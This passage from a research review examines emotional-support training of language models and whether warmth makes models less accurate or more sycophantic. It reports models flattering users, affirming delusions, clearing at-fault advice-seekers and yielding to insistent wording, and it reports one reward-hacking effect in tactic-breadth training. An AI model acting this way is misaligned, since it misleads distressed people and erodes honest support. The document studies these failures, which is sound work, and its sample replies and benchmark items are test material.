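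Models rewarded for breadth but not novelty used almost nine of the ten tactics in each reply, which made self-disclosure hard to avoid. As an unwanted side effect, the rating for self-oriented responding rose from about 1 to 3.60 in the smaller model and 4.23 in the larger one.

### Long replies and borrowed conversations

When trained on quality and novelty combined, the models wrote about 170 words per message, while the human supporters wrote 21. The length penalty was mild, since a reply of 250 tokens kept 80% of its reward. Part of the improvement probably comes from this extra length. Long replies can also be tiring to answer. One reply from the 1.7B model to someone considering therapy contained four questions. No people rated whether such replies were better.

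The models also never held a conversation, because each reply continued a transcript in which a human had written the supporter's earlier messages. The scores for the published sample replies suggest that stickiness compares each new reply with the human supporter's previous message. In one sample, the human supporter had used information and advice, the untrained 1.7B model repeated only advice, and its stickiness was 0.50. If stickiness is measured this way, a low score means that a model's tactics differ from the human supporter's, not that it varies its own.

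The samples give some reason to doubt this. The 4B model trained for quality and novelty replied to people facing burnout, a first therapist visit and job loss. All three replies began with "It sounds like you're", praised the seeker's strength and asked about one small or first step. Each reply differed from the short human message before it, but a model that wrote this way at every turn would be very repetitive.

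Zhan and colleagues chose this design because replacing a supporter's message would make the seeker's recorded answer meaningless. They also avoided live tests because distressed people would have to confide in an experimental system. A simulated seeker like RLVER's could answer the model's own messages, which would at least show whether the variety lasts beyond one reply.

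## Does training for warmth make models less accurate or more agreeable?

A reply can treat a feeling as understandable without accepting the belief or plan that comes with it. If someone writes, "My sister forgot my birthday again and I'm so hurt. She obviously doesn't care about me, so I'm not going to her wedding," the reply can say that the hurt is understandable without agreeing that the sister doesn't care or that the person should skip the wedding.

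| What the reply does | Reply |
|---|---|
| Validates the feeling | "It hurts to be forgotten, especially more than once. It may not mean she doesn't care, though. Could you tell her how you feel before you decide about the wedding?" |
| Validates the feeling and endorses the belief and the plan | "It hurts to be forgotten, especially more than once. She clearly doesn't care about you, and you're right to skip the wedding." |

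Simply counting validation gives both replies the same score. But endorsing the plan to skip the wedding could be an example of sycophancy, which researchers define as flattering a user or agreeing with them excessively.

Agreeing with users can have serious consequences. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' wellbeing, describes conversations in which users became delusional while the model kept affirming their interpretation of events. Relatives who read the conversations afterwards said the users had treated the model's ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for their beliefs.

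### Finetuning five models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style makes models less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. The conversations covered factual, creative and technical requests, advice, and requests that ChatGPT had refused. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to be warmer, instructing it to keep the meaning and factual accuracy. The warmer style included expressions of empathy, validating language and informal wording.

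The researchers finetuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. They then gave the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers: 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) reports that models trained for warmth made more errors on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. One question was whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models say this is a myth, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and describe how it could help.

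The researchers also added a sentence to each question to express an emotion, a relationship with the model or the importance of the answer. In another condition, they added a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| Message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
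| Question with admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness therefore increased the accuracy loss from warmth training by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. But well over half of the 11.9-point loss was present even when the user expressed no emotion, so the warm models had become less accurate in general, not just when comforting someone.

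The increases of 10 to 30 points in the abstract probably describe particular models and conditions, since most of the averages are lower. The test questions also differ from most support conversations, because a grieving person rarely asks a trivia question. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk if messages that combine emotion with a factual question are uncommon. They also found early evidence that warm models affirm users too much when giving personal advice, which is closer to emotional support.

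### Did warmth or finetuning cause the errors?

Any finetuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter (734 characters on average, versus 877), but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

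As the most important check, the researchers also finetuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to be "cold", using the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that finetuning itself did little to reduce accuracy. Prompting the original models to be warm, without finetuning, also tended to lower accuracy, but by a smaller amount and less consistently than warm finetuning did.

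However, cold replies also differ from ordinary ones. They are concise and direct, which might improve accuracy and so hide some damage from finetuning. A better comparison would use the original replies, as Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They finetuned three models with about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites.

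They built a second dataset of 4,803 examples from material similar to their tests. Every reply was warm in one version, while the tone in the other depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table shows the three models' average change in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows how honest a model remains under pressure to say something it doesn't believe.

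| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User conversations, original replies | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.0 | −3.3 |
| User conversations, warm replies | −5.7 | −6.7 | −5.3 | +5.0 |
| Task-matched examples, warm replies | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −15.0 |
| Task-matched examples, tone fitted to the task | −2.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 | +2.0 |

Training on the user conversations reduced accuracy by about the same amount whether or not the replies were warm, while training on task-matched examples with warm replies barely reduced it. On this evidence, the choice of training data affects factual accuracy more than tone does.

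Honesty fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models after training on task-matched examples with uniformly warm replies. Fitting the tone to the task avoided most of this loss. The title's claim that empathy is not to blame therefore holds better for factual knowledge than for resisting pressure.

Some of the task-matched examples came from the training portions of the datasets used in the tests, so the models had been trained on similar questions. This could have offset some damage from warmth. The study's separate test of sycophancy is also inconclusive, because the models gave the sycophantic answer in at least 93% of cases before any finetuning, which left little room for an increase.

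Both studies' results may hold for the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used small models and about ten times as many conversations, so finetuning could do more damage whatever the tone. The cold control used much larger models, and finetuning seems to have done them little damage. Neither study finetuned a large model on the original replies, which would be the most direct way to separate the two explanations.

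Prompting models to be warm also had mixed effects on accuracy. One prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%, while a prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional content preserved its accuracy. The first prompt raised Llama 8B's score on mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved its score on medical reasoning.

Researchers also disagree about how warmth finetuning affects safety. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that it makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful output, which the refusal test by Ibrahim and colleagues did not detect. Cheung and Yang suspect that the way researchers build the training data may be responsible. They instead pair disagreeable users with warm replies that calm the situation, so the model trains on examples of warmth that don't simply go along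 with the user.

### How often do models side with the user?

Even without extra training for warmth, models validate and agree with people more than other people do. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 11 models using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain. It defines social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much, by affirming them or by not challenging them.

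On 3,027 requests for personal advice, an LLM judge labelled the models' replies and replies from people.

| Behaviour | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Validating the user's emotions or perspective | 72 | 22 |
| Giving indirect suggestions instead of clear guidance | 84 | 21 |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 88 | 60 |

The gap in validation alone does not show that models do anything wrong. The people who replied were often strangers giving practical advice, and some may have been too blunt. Cheng and colleagues say that the right amount of validation depends on the context and that people's answers are only a practical baseline.

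Siding with someone who is at fault is a clearer problem. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, tested eight models on posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models cleared writers whom readers had judged at fault in 42% of cases, with a range of 18% to 65%. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because a park had no bins. Readers blamed the writer, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

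A model might side with writers whom Reddit users judged to be in the wrong because its moral standards differ from theirs. To test this, the 2026 study used GPT-4o to retell 1,591 conflicts from the other person's point of view. Readers had sided with the original writer in all of them. A model with any consistent standard should side with only one person in each conflict. On average, models told both people they were not in the wrong in 48% of conflicts.

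| Model | Validation of advice-seekers (points above people) | Conflicts in which the model cleared both sides (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 68 |

Claude validated advice-seekers almost as much as Llama did but cleared both sides of blame far less often. Qwen validated least and still cleared both sides in most conflicts. Across all 11 models, the correlation between the two measures is practically zero (−0.04). Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate, but a model can evidently validate a lot without taking the user's side.

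Cheng and colleagues' attempt to make Llama less sycophantic supports this, because reducing its validation did not make its judgements more consistent. After they used DPO to make it less indirect, it validated advice-seekers only 6 points more than people did, but it told both sides they were not at fault in 75% of conflicts.

Developers' training data may encourage models to validate users. In three datasets of paired replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies and 33% of the others contained validation. The difference is small, but training on many such pairs could amplify it. According to Cheng and colleagues, other research has found that people become less willing to take responsibility and apologise after a model validates their actions.

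### Agreeing about how someone feels

A model can also be too agreeable about the feelings themselves. Oram, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B on 1,195 emotional support conversations. Each model first wrote an exaggerated version and a toned-down version of the seeker's emotion. It then read the conversation and answered a question about its own description at one of three levels:

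1. Neutral: "Is the seeker feeling existentially void?"
2. Suggestive: "Looks like the seeker is feeling existentially void. Do you agree?"
3. Insistent: "Clearly, the seeker is feeling existentially void. Do you agree?"

Oram and colleagues treated every description as false and counted how often each model disagreed. All three models disagreed less as the wording became more insistent. Claude did best with exaggerated emotions, but all three were poor at rejecting toned-down ones.

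The results for toned-down emotions are hard to interpret because many of those descriptions may have been true, so agreeing with them was not necessarily a mistake. Someone who feels anxious about a job may well feel uncertain too. Oram and colleagues say that the toned-down version might be compatible with the original emotion, and the psychologist who checked the descriptions considered both correct.

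The effect of wording is better evidence of sycophancy, because only the questioner's confidence changes while the conversation and the description stay the same. However, the model is answering someone else's question about the seeker, not replying to the seeker. The study shows that confident wording can sway these older models' judgments of a person's feelings, but it doesn't test whether training for warmth made them more susceptible.

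### Can models be warm without agreeing?

Validation is a standard part of human support, and the Association for Psychological Science notes that models' supportive replies resemble what counselling programmes and listening workshops teach. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) argues that validation can build rapport and becomes a problem only in excess. A benchmark that counts all validation as sycophancy would therefore penalise good support.

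*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of ELEPHANT and scores the two behaviours separately. In its test, a simulated user keeps pressing for a particular answer over five messages. One score covers sycophancy, such as changing a conclusion because the user insists. The other covers failures of validation, such as ignoring or exaggerating a fear the user has shared. The scores come from an LLM judge, which agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

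The researchers tested eight models released in 2026. With an ordinary prompt, the models showed sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the scenarios that tested for it. Seven of the eight failed at validation in at most 5.5% of the relevant scenarios. The eighth, xAI's Grok 4.6, failed in 26.4% but had the lowest rate of sycophancy. Nearly all the sycophancy appeared after the first reply, so tests with a single message would miss most of it.

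Two other prompts show how far instructions can change this balance. One told the models to put accuracy first, and the other asked them to hold their position while acknowledging what the user had shared.

| Model | Prompt | Sycophancy (%) | Failed validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9 | 0.9 |
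| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2 | 0.9 or less |

The accuracy prompt made models less sycophantic but often colder. The balanced prompt removed more than half of the sycophancy in these two models without making them colder, so warmth and agreement are at least partly separable. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

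The best evidence on training comes from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the model became more willing to absolve writers who were at fault only when some of the simulated users secretly wanted validation. However, this doesn't prove that a model can become much warmer without becoming less accurate or more agreeable. The trained models scored between 48 and 58 on EQ-Bench3, compared with 50.3 before training, so the warmth of some may have changed little.

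Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory to check whether training with validation-seekers had made the model worse at recognising fault or just readier to take the writer's side. If H is the share of blameless writers that the model clears and F is the share of at-fault writers it clears, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes better between the two groups, and a lower c means it clears everyone more readily. Before training, H was 0.61 and F was 0.34, so d′ was 0.69 and c was 0.07. When half of the training users wanted validation, c was about 0.46 lower than when none did, while d′ did not fall. Starting from the pre-training values, a drop of that size would raise H to about 0.77 and F to about 0.52 if d′ stayed the same.

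After training, the model distinguished writers who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but its threshold for taking the writer's side was lower. Asking for honesty reduced this effect only slightly. Training raised the rate of clearing at-fault writers by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no such request.

The researchers also tested published models that other groups had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable ones were more likely than the models they started from to clear at-fault writers who had asked for honesty. Kardia-R1 had the largest increase, from 30% to 64%. The larger of the two models trained with MINT, the method that rewards new tactics, showed no clear increase. The results show that the problem is not limited to one laboratory's simulation, but they can't show which choices caused the increases,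 because the models differ in their data and rewards as well as their training methods.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss increases in agreeableness. Models trained for warmth scored about the same as before on a standard sycophancy test, and their scores on ELEPHANT's measure of validation didn't rise. That measure counts most warm replies as validating, even when they point out what the user did wrong.

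### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version set a default style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful", according to OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that Anthropic has also written of wanting its models to have a warm relationship with users. Later in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy.

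OpenAI said it had worked to minimise sycophancy in GPT-5, but Cheng and colleagues found mixed results. GPT-5 told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault about half as often as GPT-4o did (22% against 40%), and it validated advice-seekers somewhat less. But when users said something based on a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", GPT-5 accepted the assumption 95% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. Such assumptions are common in messages from distressed people, and a model can accept one without saying anything that sounds like flattery.

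On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, while supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

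In the wedding example, one short reply can acknowledge the hurt (care), question the belief about the sister (honesty) and leave the decision to the user (human agency). It is harder to decide how firmly to question the belief when the user is very distressed or insists on it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new document similar overall to the previous version, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do when the choice is difficult.
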